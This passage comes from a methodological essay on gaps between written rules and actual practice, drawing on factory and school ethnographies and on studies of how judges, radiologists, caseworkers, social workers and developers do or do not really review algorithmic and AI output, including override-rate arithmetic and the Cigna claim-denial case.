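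In the "punishment-centered" pattern, one side tries to enforce a rule and the other resists. Management, for instance, prohibited missing work without a good excuse, and workers who broke this rule could lose further days' pay. Workers can also impose such a rule on managers. For example, the plant had to advertise vacancies internally and let workers bid for them, which supervisors disliked because it limited their choice.

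| | No-smoking rule (mock) | Safety rules (representative) | Absence rule (punishment-centered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | The insurer | Managers and workers | Managers |
| What usually happened | Workers broke it and managers let them | Both sides enforced it | Managers punished violations and workers resented it |
| How people explained violations | Human nature | Ignorance or carelessness | Deliberate disobedience |

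The last row of the table helps fieldworkers because people often explain a violation more frankly than they describe their own compliance. A foreman who says "you can't stop a man smoking" reveals that he does not expect anyone to follow the rule.

Mock and representative rules are easy to confuse without direct observation, because neither causes much conflict. A researcher could not tell the smoking rule from the safety rules using grievance records, or using the insurance inspector's records, since the inspector saw people obeying the smoking rule. The gap for that rule depends on which days count as practice, because it was close to 0 during inspections and close to 1 on an ordinary day.

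Gouldner's three types of rule coexisted in the plant, so a single compliance score for the whole plant would have hidden the most interesting result. But the study discusses only a few rules of each type in detail, so it cannot show what proportion of factory rules are ceremonial.

The plant had also changed managers. The previous one, whom the workers called Old Doug, had been lenient, and they had grown used to borrowing tools and taking materials for repairs at home. His successor enforced the rules more strictly, which caused resentment. A change of manager helps a fieldworker because people complain about losing arrangements they might never have mentioned otherwise.

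### A principal who enforced the policy

Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes a similar change, observed during a two-year ethnography of an urban elementary school. The school had officially accepted accountability, the idea that teachers should answer for their work and their pupils' results, but teachers had largely run their classrooms as they thought best. A new principal then began to enforce the policy by monitoring lessons, grading and discipline.

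Hallett calls this recoupling, in which a loosely connected policy and practice become tightly linked. Teachers called the result "turmoil". They lost routines they had relied on, became unsure what the school expected of them, and came to oppose the principal.

This supports Meyer and Rowan's claim that decoupling can protect the work, since the teachers had been using their freedom to keep their classrooms predictable. It does not show that the school was better off before. Teachers who are used to little supervision may dislike any increase in it, even one that helps their pupils, and the study had no comparison group to show the effect on learning. Because the study covered one principal at one school, it is also hard to separate the policy from the way she enforced it. In an earlier article about the same school, under the pseudonym Costen Elementary, Hallett (2007) argued that people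 who win deference from colleagues can use it to define a situation in ways that secure compliance. The same rule might therefore cause less trouble under a principal the teachers already respected.

Stricter accountability can also produce new ceremonies. Duncan and Everitt (2022), in *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, studied evaluations that state law required. They found that principals often allowed, and sometimes helped, teachers to put on a "dog and pony show" during a formal evaluation, with a lesson that followed the district's teaching policy but differed from the teacher's usual teaching. The principals were trying to reduce the stress that evaluations caused.

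This kind of ceremony is hard to detect from records, because the principal did watch a lesson and the form may describe it accurately. Even a second evaluator in the room would probably agree with the first. Only somebody who also saw the teacher's ordinary lessons could tell that this one was unusual.

### How a fieldworker checks a rule

The same approach would work at the welfare agency described earlier, where a caseworker must review every automated benefit denial. A fieldworker would do the following:

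1. Collect the written rule, along with the form, the training material and any earlier versions. Note who must do what, by when, and with what power to change the result.
2. Ask people at several levels, separately, what they do. "Tell me about the last denial you reviewed" is a better question than "How do you review denials?", which invites people to recite the rule.
3. Watch ordinary days as well as inspection days. Choose some of the ordinary days by lot, so that neither the manager nor the fieldworker's own convenience determines what the fieldworker sees.
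4. Follow one case from start to finish, noting the time of each step.
5. Note what happens when somebody breaks the rule. See who notices, what they say about it, and whether anything changes.
6. Watch what happens when the step would stop the work, for example when a monthly deadline is an hour away and 60 files are still waiting.

Following one case can reveal problems that a survey of separate steps would miss. Suppose the software denies Ms. Ortega's claim on Monday night and the mail room sends the denial letter at 9 on Tuesday morning. A caseworker opens the file at 2 that afternoon, reads it carefully for 20 minutes and marks it as reviewed. Each record is accurate, but the review came too late to stop the letter, and if the caseworker cannot recall a denial, the review could not have helped Ms. Ortega.

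Fieldworkers also need to watch enough cases. If staff skip a step in a fraction p of cases, independently of one another, then:

chance of seeing at least one skipped step in n cases = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If caseworkers skip 5% of reviews, a fieldworker who watches 20 has a 64% chance of seeing at least one skipped. Watching 59 raises the chance to 95%. These figures are too optimistic if the skipped reviews all happen just before the monthly deadline, because a fieldworker could watch hundreds of reviews in a quiet week and see none skipped. Spreading 60 observations over different staff, shifts and times of the month is usually better than watching 200 at one desk.

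### Signs of a ceremonial procedure

Several things that a fieldworker can see suggest that a step is ceremonial, but each also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Staff complete the forms afterward, in batches | They did the checks on time and saved the paperwork for a quiet hour | Watch whether the check happens before the decision |
| Nobody suffers any consequence for skipping the step | Supervisors treat omissions as honest mistakes and correct them in private | See whether the same person skips it again |
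| Staff do the step only when an inspector is due | On other days they do a shorter check that works just as well | Compare what each version catches |
| Every form has the same wording | The cases are alike, or the software supplies the text | Look at the forms for the most unusual cases |
| Staff cannot explain what the step is for | Experienced people do it by habit, or the reason is known elsewhere in the organization | Ask whoever designed it, then watch a difficult case |
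| Nobody reads the completed forms | The organization keeps them for rare events, such as accidents or lawsuits | Find out what happened to the forms after the last such event |
| The step never delays or changes anything | Colleagues fix problems earlier because they know the check is coming | Watch the earlier stages, or slip in a planted test case |

A lack of punishment is especially easy to misread. Managers at the gypsum plant let smoking go unpunished because they did not care about the rule against it. But people attributed breaches of the safety rules to ignorance or carelessness, which call for training more than punishment. A fieldworker who counted only punishments could mistake the safety rules for mock rules and conclude that the plant took only the absence rule seriously.

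What people do under pressure is probably better evidence than any of the paperwork. If caseworkers delay the mailing to finish their reviews, they must think the reviews matter. But if they mark the last 60 files as reviewed in five minutes, the review was mostly a formality that day, even if they review files carefully the rest of the month. The fieldworker should record what happens on both quiet and busy days.

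### Asking people and watching them

Interviews take much less time than fieldwork, so a researcher can conduct them at many organizations. Boiral, for example, used them to compare nine certified Canadian organizations, which would have taken one ethnographer many years. Sociologists disagree about how much researchers can learn about practice from interviews.

Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, call it the "attitudinal fallacy" to infer what people do in a situation from what they say about it. One of their examples is a study from the 1930s, in which Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one refused to serve them. When LaPiere asked the same businesses six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. (LaPiere's own presence may have made the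 couple more welcome, and the person who answered the question may not have been the one who had served them.)

Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared a survey of employers with an audit study. The survey answers implied that employers would call back 61.7% of Black applicants with a criminal record. When testers posing as such applicants applied for real jobs, employers called back 14.7%. These employers sounded less prejudiced than they acted, the opposite of what LaPiere found among business owners. Researchers therefore cannot correct interviews by assuming that everyone exaggerates their good behavior.

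People may give inaccurate answers without lying. Jerolmack and Khan describe a study in which factory workers overstated how often they attended union meetings. Lois Dean, who had observed them, thought they were unconsciously answering a different question, such as how often it would be appropriate to attend. In a small Kansas town, residents said drinking was wrong and voted to keep the town dry, though many drank moderately at home. The sociologist Charles Warriner thought they sincerely supported the rule as a public standard.

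A caseworker who says "we review every denial" may be doing something similar. The statement describes what the agency expects and what the caseworker considers proper, but the caseworker may not have counted the exceptions.

Interviews can rank offices wrongly if some staff overstate compliance more than others. If everyone overstated it by the same amount, the answers would be inaccurate but would still show which offices comply more. But Jerolmack and Khan cite research in which Americans overstated their church attendance about twofold while Europeans did not overstate theirs. Similarly, staff at an office that inspectors visit more often may have learned to give answers that sound more compliant.

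Lamont and Swidler object that whether attitudes match behavior is too narrow a question, and that researchers should choose a method according to what they want to know. Interviews can reveal how people classify others, what they aspire to and how they imagine their lives. They can also cover behavior that a researcher could hardly observe, such as condom use. Seeing what people do does not reveal why they do it. *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory 2020) summarizes another reply, that talk is itself a kind of action. A manager who assures a regulator that reviews take place is acting in this sense, but giving the assurance is a different action from carrying out a review.

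Others also tried to limit the criticism. Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem*, offered three suggestions for moderating it, and Vaisey (2014), in *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy*, called for many methods in the study of culture. The two sides are closer than these titles suggest, since Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events and practices that a researcher cannot observe, and that accounts sometimes predict conduct well, as they do for voting. They ask researchers to show that an account predicts conduct well before treating it as evidence of behavior.

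Jerolmack and Khan's argument is the better one when the goal is to measure the gap between policy and practice. Someone's claim in an interview that they follow a rule is weak evidence that they do, particularly when their job may depend on the answer. If they admit to skipping the rule, that is much stronger evidence, because people rarely have a reason to make up such an admission.

Interviews can also expose a gap when people at different levels give different accounts. *Lost in Translation*, by Voxted, Kappel and Hasle, draws on 88 interviews with 114 people at four large Greenlandic companies, from top executives to workers. Executives said that health and safety at work was a high priority, yet first-line managers and workers remained passive about it. The interviews suggested that this was because executives communicated vaguely and local managers and workers were unsure what to do,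 so they carried out superficial activities that achieved little. An observer on the factory floor might have seen those activities without learning what the executives thought they had asked for. But the interviews could not establish how often anyone properly completed a risk assessment. Finding that out would have required watching people or checking records.

### What fieldwork can miss

A fieldworker usually studies one site, and it may be unusual. Lamont and Swidler raise this problem about a well-known ethnography by Jay MacLeod, who compared a rebellious group of white youths with an ambitious group of Black youths in one housing project. MacLeod might have met different groups, and the comparison would then have looked quite different. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing sites that differ in some important way, such as one office with frequent inspections and one with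 few, or by comparing units within a site, as Gouldner did with the mine and the factory above it. Once fieldwork has identified a reliable sign of ceremony, such as a review time later than the mailing time, other researchers can look for it in the records of hundreds of offices.

Access is a more serious problem for research on decoupling, because organizations that decouple have a reason to avoid scrutiny. Those that admit a fieldworker may have less to hide than the rest, and they may also show the fieldworker their best department. A researcher can report how many organizations refused, ask for access to every shift before starting, and talk to former employees, who have less to lose (though some may have grudges). A regulator or court that can order access could avoid much of this selection bias, but staff might then treat the fieldworker as an inspector.

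Permission from one group can also make another suspicious. Gouldner's team approached the company and the union at almost the same time, hoping that neither would think the researchers worked for the other. The team later realized it should also have approached the plant's managers separately, because they had their own interests and could easily suspect that headquarters had sent the researchers to check on them.

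The fieldworker's presence can also change what people do. A long stay reduces this effect, because few people can keep up a performance for months while doing their jobs. Fieldworkers can also learn from how people react to other visitors. People at the gypsum plant who hid their smoking from the insurance inspector did not manage to hide it from the researchers. But workers may relax about smoking and still conceal something that could get them fired.

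Records from before the fieldworker arrived can help show whether staff behaved differently because they were being watched. Suppose the median review at the welfare agency took 2 minutes before the study, 6 minutes in the fieldworker's first week and 2 minutes again by the third month. The first week's notes then probably describe a performance, and the later notes are more likely to describe ordinary practice. If the median stays at 6 minutes, the fieldworker may have changed the practice, or the agency may have hired more staff.

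Finally, the researcher has to judge whether a review was real or ceremonial, and one who went looking for decoupling may see it too readily. It helps to write down what happened before interpreting it, because other people can then assess a note such as "opened the file for eight seconds and did not scroll". It also helps to look for cases that contradict the emerging conclusion. Staff can comment on a draft, although they have an interest in how it portrays them.

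A second observer can classify the same cases independently. Some agreement will happen by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers watch 100 reviews, each calls 70 of them ceremonial, and they agree on 80. If each had chosen their 70 at random, they would be expected to agree on 58% of the reviews (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, so their agreement is much weaker than 80% suggests. The observers should then discuss the 20 disputed reviews, agree on a clearer definition and test it on new cases. Even a high kappa would not prove them right, because two observers with the same training can make the same mistake. Fieldworkers who watch professionals use algorithms face the same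 difficulty, since a review that takes an expert only a few seconds may still be a proper check of a familiar kind of case.

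## Watching professionals work with algorithms

When a professional uses an algorithm, the software usually logs what it displayed, what the person clicked and what they decided. The log doesn't show whether the person thought about the output. By watching and interviewing professionals, researchers have found two opposite gaps between policy and practice. In one, an organization has officially adopted a tool, but its staff ignore it and go on deciding as before. In the other, the organization promises that a person reviews the tool's output, but that person accepts it without really considering it.

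Narrowing one gap between policy and practice can widen the other. If a welfare agency tells caseworkers to give the software's recommendations more weight, those who ignored the software may start to use it. But caseworkers who already approve every recommendation will have even less reason to read the case files.

### Resistance in courts and newsrooms

*Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) uses ethnographic fieldwork at several sites to compare criminal courts in the United States with web newsrooms. The courts had tools that estimate the risk a defendant poses, and the newsrooms had software that tracks how many people read each article. Managers promoted the tools, but in both fields Christin found a gap between their intended and actual effects. Staff limited the tools' influence by dragging their feet, gaming the tools and openly criticizing them. Stanford News (2017) reported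 that many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores at all. One former prosecutor had little confidence in them, partly because it was unclear how the scores were produced.

Foot-dragging may show up in a log if the log records whether anyone opened the score. Open critique won't appear there, though a fieldworker will hear it. Gaming is the most misleading of the three because it can make a tool look influential. Suppose a court officer thinks a defendant should go home before trial, and changes a doubtful answer on the risk form from "unstable housing" to "stable housing". The score falls from high to medium, and the judge releases the defendant. In the log, the judge appears to have followed the algorithm, but the officer really made the decision.

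Brayne and Christin found similar resistance among police officers and legal professionals, including what they call data obfuscation, or manipulating a system's data to make it useless. They argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible, and so less accountable, parts of an organization rather than replacing it. In the example, discretion moved from the judge to the officer who filled in the form.

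### Judges who never saw the recommendation

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature required the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment tool for judges. The courts began using it, at least officially, in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties and found that nearly all ignored it. Two said they regularly consulted the tool, but neither could recall a case in which it had affected what they did.

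The tool calculates a score from 0 to 18 using facts such as age and prior convictions. After years of public criticism, the commission stopped showing judges the score. The sentencing form now shows the words "Additional Information" if a defendant is at low or high risk, without specifying which. The words are a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing. Most judges already had settled habits about when to order a report, and nearly half did not find the reports useful.

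Many judges knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another was attending an online training session for judges while talking to Pruss, and this kind of inattention during training may partly explain why so few judges knew about the tool.

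The commission's own data showed no change in how often judges ordered reports, and the interviews showed that many judges had never looked at the recommendations. Without the interviews, the unchanged rate could have meant that judges had considered the recommendations and rejected them, which the policy allowed because the advice was not binding.

Pruss approached 86 judges. Those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk assessment than the rest, which strengthens the result, since even they ignored the tool. A judge who takes pride in independence might understate a tool's influence (one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot"), but the commission's data make it unlikely that this explains much of how little judges said they used it.

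This gap may have done some good. A background report can take 60 days or more, so a judge who followed the recommendation for a low-risk defendant might have kept them in jail longer.

### The same click in three radiology departments

Interviews worked well in Pennsylvania because most judges freely admitted to ignoring the tool, but they are less useful when everybody uses a tool in some sense. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months in a large American teaching hospital, where they watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews.

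Three departments used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer, breast cancer and delayed bone growth in children. Doctors formed their own opinion first and then looked at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. The two differed in most cases.

In the lung department, the AI often marked spots the doctors had not. They zoomed in on each one, scrolled through neighboring images, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices". One doctor examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. When the AI results failed to load, another doctor messaged and phoned a technician, put the case aside, and only reluctantly finished it without the results.

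Breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on an average case. They usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them as false alarms. Many considered the tool an extra chore.

In the bone-age department, the software entered its estimate directly into the draft report. It gave an age in years and months, while the doctors worked in whole years, and about two-thirds of its estimates differed from theirs. In those cases, the doctors tended to look again at the same x-ray and textbook, learn nothing new and keep their first opinion.

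Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the breast and bone-age doctors either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection, but nearly all the cases they describe involve doctors ignoring it. Their distinction between doctors who engaged with the AI's results and those who didn't is also less clear for bone age. A doctor who returns to an x-ray to find out why the AI gave a different answer is making an effort, but has only one image to examine, while a lung scan offers many images and settings. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that this difference mattered, along with time pressure and whether the tool could reduce the doctors' uncertainty.

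The study does not show that the lung doctors' approach made them more accurate, because the researchers lacked long-term results for the patients. In one breast case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the AI had not marked, and a second radiologist judged it harmless. Following the AI might have spared the patient a visit, but one case cannot show whether ignoring the AI was usually a mistake.

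### Why the diagnosis does not reveal the review

Suppose the AI marks a spot on a lung scan that the doctor had not noted. The hospital's records might then look like this:

| What the doctor does | AI result opened | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the spot with last year's scan and recognizes a piece of bone | Yes | No nodule |
| Assumes that it is another false alarm | Yes | No nodule |
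| Examines the spot and agrees that it is a nodule | Yes | Nodule |
| Copies the AI's result without looking | Yes | Nodule |

Records of whether a doctor accepted or rejected the AI's result do not show how carefully the doctor checked it. Review times help only a little, since a careful check can be quick, as when one lung radiologist recognized two marked areas as normal parts of bones. The records also do not show whether a doctor accepted a nodule from the AI or had already found it, unless doctors have to record their first opinion before they see the AI's result.

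The difference can matter a great deal to patients. For example, an AI might mark 100 spots that two doctors had passed over, 10 of which are real nodules. If each doctor accepts 20 marks and rejects 80, both have an override rate of 80%. Suppose the first doctor examines every spot and accepts all 10 real nodules, while the second accepts 20 marks at random. The second doctor will find only 2 of the nodules on average.

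### Ethics staff and product launches

Some technology companies also promise to review an algorithm before they release it. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied the people responsible for this work. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former AI ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. They did not watch companies make product decisions, so their account of the obstacles to this work relies on what interviewees told them.

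The interviewees said that colleagues were generally friendly to their work but that company leaders gave them little authority. Product managers controlled the time and money, and launch dates took priority. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a major change would delay the launch. In those cases, a record that the team had consulted its ethics staff would be accurate, even though the staff had little chance to change the product.

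Performance targets were another obstacle, because companies rewarded teams for revenue or user numbers, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify. One former intern had looked for proof that restricting a harmful feature would cost the company less than leaving it alone, and did not recall anyone finding it. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams. Such changes broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done. Another interviewee left a company partly because he expected to have to tell a team not to launch, with no protection if he did.

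Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of nondisclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, and people whose advice was unsuccessful have some reason to blame the organization. By contrast, a director outside the ethics teams said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and such problems rarely arose. Academics had publicly criticized his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

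The interviews are good evidence of how a review can lack substance, but not of how often this happens. A stronger test would compare the ethics staff's written recommendations with the products the companies launched, as researchers compared announced buybacks with completed ones.

### Checking work that AI has drafted

With generative AI, the software often drafts the work and a professional signs it. In the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, Parker (2026) describes an Ada Lovelace Institute study of tools that transcribe and summarize social workers' meetings, based on interviews with 39 people in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Parker quotes the study's finding that social workers took full responsibility for these tools but had very different ideas about what a "human in the loop" meant. Some spent hours checking the AI's notes and others only minutes. CASCAIDr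 (2026), a British advice service on social care, points out that social workers had to sign off the notes, yet some skimmed the text and pasted it into the record. The sign-off alone would not show how carefully a social worker had checked the notes.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents, which can plan and carry out programming tasks by themselves. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many relied on its plan, its test results or a quick skim instead of reading all the code. One developer, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." It is doubtful that someone so new to the language could judge the code well, even by reading every line.

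Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They have a point, since good tests can catch errors that a tired reader would miss. But the tests have to cover the right things, and the agent may have written them too. Practice varied, and one developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer's knowledge of the code. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave agents fairly small tasks, so the study may understate how hard it is to review longer ones.

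In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Someone reading a log of their clicks and tests could easily have concluded that they had reviewed the code diligently, even when they had missed the defect.

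Reviewers can also stay busy while paying less attention to information the AI lacks. *Does AI Crowd Out Context* found that radiologists engaged less with patients' clinical histories when they could also see an AI prediction, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. Some of this is rational, because a better reading of the image leaves less for the history to add. But the histories lost about 2.6 times as much value as that would justify.

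Other reviewers do far more than an organization intended. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) asked workshop participants to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by trying to grade all the tests themselves and compare the results. This does check the AI, but it saves no work, so an organization that adopted AI to handle more cases could not keep it up for long.

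### Whether fieldwork can scale

Lebovitz and colleagues observed for roughly half an hour per case. At that rate, observing the cases in Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues' *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (2026) would take about 118,000 hours, or nearly 60 years of full-time work. That study instead used editing data from notes that AI had drafted for 1,295 clinicians. Such data can show how much of a note clinicians changed, but not whether they read the rest.

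Even the edits people make to AI drafts are ambiguous, because a log of them doesn't show the reasons. A worker quoted in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) removes filler from AI-written text and sometimes adds a grammatical error so that colleagues will think a human wrote it. A log would record the added error as a human correction. Guo, Hu and colleagues had to interview clinicians to learn why they edit AI drafts (*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 2026).

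Where there is an independent record of the work, researchers can test a review without watching it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at a Melbourne hospital, collected the transcript of each consultation, the AI's uncorrected note and the doctor's final version. With these, a researcher can find errors in the AI's note and count how many the doctor fixed:

catch rate = errors corrected ÷ errors in the AI's draft

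If the drafts contain 40 errors and doctors correct 30, the catch rate is 0.75. Somebody still has to compare the documents to calculate this rate, and a transcript leaves out anything the doctor saw but did not say aloud.

Some use of AI leaves no official record. Participants in *Configuration Work* (2025) said workers underreport their use of language models because others may consider it lazy or incompetent. The researchers therefore enlisted workers to study their own use over six to eight months, partly by annotating their conversations with AI. This method can record use that an outside observer could not see, but it depends on volunteers being candid.

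Fieldwork itself can scale indirectly, if researchers use a small number of observed cases to interpret a much larger log. Suppose observers in a lung department identify 100 real reviews and 100 empty ones. Doctors opened an earlier scan after seeing the AI's result in 75 of the real reviews and 10 of the empty ones. If the log shows that they did so in 62% of all reviews, then:

share of real reviews = (0.62 − 0.10) ÷ (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.80

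The estimate from the log alone would be 62%, because the log misses experts who can judge a spot without an earlier scan. The correction works only if opening a scan means the same thing throughout the log. It would not work for the bone-age doctors, who usually had one x-ray and a textbook. It would also fail if managers rewarded doctors for opening earlier scans, since doctors could open them without looking at them. Researchers would have to observe a new sample whenever the tool or the incentives changed.

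## Override rates and review times in job centers and health insurance

Auditors who want to know whether people really check a computer's decisions usually start with the system's log, where they can easily find how often reviewers override the system and how long they spend on each case. Very short review times sometimes come close to proving that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions, but a very low override rate almost never does.

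### What an override rate combines

An override can correct an error or introduce one, and the rate counts both:

override rate = (system error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct outputs × share wrongly changed)

Suppose a welfare agency's software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. One caseworker corrects 40 of the errors but also wrongly changes 10 correct decisions. Another caseworker changes 50 decisions at random. Both have an override rate of 5%.

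| Caseworker | Software errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| Changes 50 at random (average result) | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 5% | 95 |
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| Perfect, with better software | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |

The last column assumes that every decision is a yes or a no, so changing a wrong one makes it right. The caseworker who changes decisions at random ends up with more wrong decisions than the one who approves everything. The perfect caseworker changes only one decision in 200, so their override rate is almost the same as that of the caseworker who approves everything.

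The software's error rate alone would not be enough to tell these people apart, because the equation would still have two unknowns. The auditor also needs someone independent to recheck samples of both the changed and the unchanged decisions. The unchanged decisions take more work because errors among them are rare, so a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. The careful caseworker left 10 errors among 950 approvals, so a random sample of 200 approvals would contain about two. Finding two errors in 200 is consistent with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the caseworker could have caught anywhere from 54% to 97% of the software's errors.

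Real override rates are just as hard to interpret. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to predict which inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it flags go on to reoffend. Whether this means staff defer to it too much depends largely on how many inmates it flags. At that agreement rate, staff would override 32 of every 1,000 predictions. If the tool flagged 300 of those 1,000 inmates, about 246 of them would not reoffend, and 32 overrides could correct only a small share of these errors. If it flagged 30, about 25 would not reoffend, and 32 overrides could in principle correct them all. Some of the wrong predictions may also have been impossible to spot at the time.

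### Polish job centers

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. According to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights, the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose the profile. Profile I covered 2% of unemployed people, profile II 65% and profile III 33%, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the scheme shut about a third of the unemployed out of most programs and gave them no right of appeal.

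Clerks formally had the final say but changed very few profiles. HIIG reports that many treated the computer's result as decisive, and that the rules made a profile hard to change once the system had assigned it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says more generally that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish scheme, argues that earlier research paid too much attention to the reviewer's mental limitations. It finds that policy, the organization, professional norms and the technology itself influenced how clerks oversaw the system.

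Clerks rarely overrode the software, which is decent evidence that they were not using the discretion they had on paper. It is much weaker evidence that they let errors through, because there was no record of the profile each person should have had. Later employment would not settle the question either. If someone in profile III was still out of work a year later, the profile may have been correct, or it may have kept them out of a training program that would have helped them find work.

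Counting overrides may also have missed some of the clerks' influence. Like the court officer in the earlier example, a clerk could have steered the result by changing an answer. For instance, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 preset answers to choose from. HIIG reports that people did game the system.

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, gathered statistics from 100 labor offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal. Appeals would have protected the unemployed and given auditors a second source of evidence about the clerks' decisions.

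### Frequent overrides of the wrong cases

A high override rate can be misleading too. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a national math test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and chose to receive a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources were equally accurate. The recommendation automatically became the prediction for 108 randomly chosen participants, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

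These monitors changed 63% of the recommendations, even though each was already filled in and accepting it took no effort. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who could not change the recommendations (p = 0.04). The loss of accuracy is small, but because the ability to intervene was assigned at random, it is a direct estimate of the effect of review. Such an estimate is much harder to obtain for real decisions, such as those of bail judges.

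The monitors also intervened in the wrong cases. About a quarter of the recommendations were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, which Sele and Chugunova counted as a large error.

| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations adjusted | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of an adjustment, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |

An average adjustment of 9.6 percentiles, even in the right direction, would leave most of a 26-percentile error uncorrected. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

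The experiment may be a little harsh on human reviewers. The monitors had the same information as the model and received no feedback, so neither could have predicted that a student would do unusually well for reasons missing from the profile. Professionals often have information that the software lacks, and call screeners at one child-protection hotline did override faulty scores more often than sound ones. Still, the experiment shows that people can intervene in most cases and make the results slightly worse. An auditor who saw only the override rate would have taken those interventions as a sign of good independent judgment.

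### Setting a target

A regulator worried about rubber-stamping might require reviewers to override at least 5% of decisions. The easiest way to comply is to change 50 decisions in every 1,000 without reading any of them. A reviewer who wanted to avoid both effort and blame would choose borderline cases, where the change would be hard to prove wrong, or make trivial changes, such as shortening a benefit by a day.

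The target would also put accurate reviewers at a disadvantage when the software is accurate. If the software makes 5 errors in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who corrects all five must then change 45 correct decisions to reach the target, which leaves applicants worse off than if there had been no review. The organization could also game the target by setting the software to make obvious mistakes for its staff to correct.

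A maximum would cause the opposite problem. If managers treat an override rate above 5% as a sign of a difficult employee, a reviewer who reaches that limit on the 20th has a reason to approve everything for the rest of the month. It is safer to reward accuracy on independently rechecked cases, as the Gujarat experiment did with its auditors, and not tie anyone's pay to the override rate.

### Seconds per claim at Cigna

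Review times became the main evidence in a dispute over Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial.

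Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials at once.

The number of denials is nearly as informative as the recorded review times. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. In 320 working hours with no other duties, the doctor could have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each claim on average. Working day and night for all 59 days would have allowed 42 seconds. An auditor can make this calculation without relying on the review times recorded by the software, but it does depend on an accurate spreadsheet of denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about those numbers.

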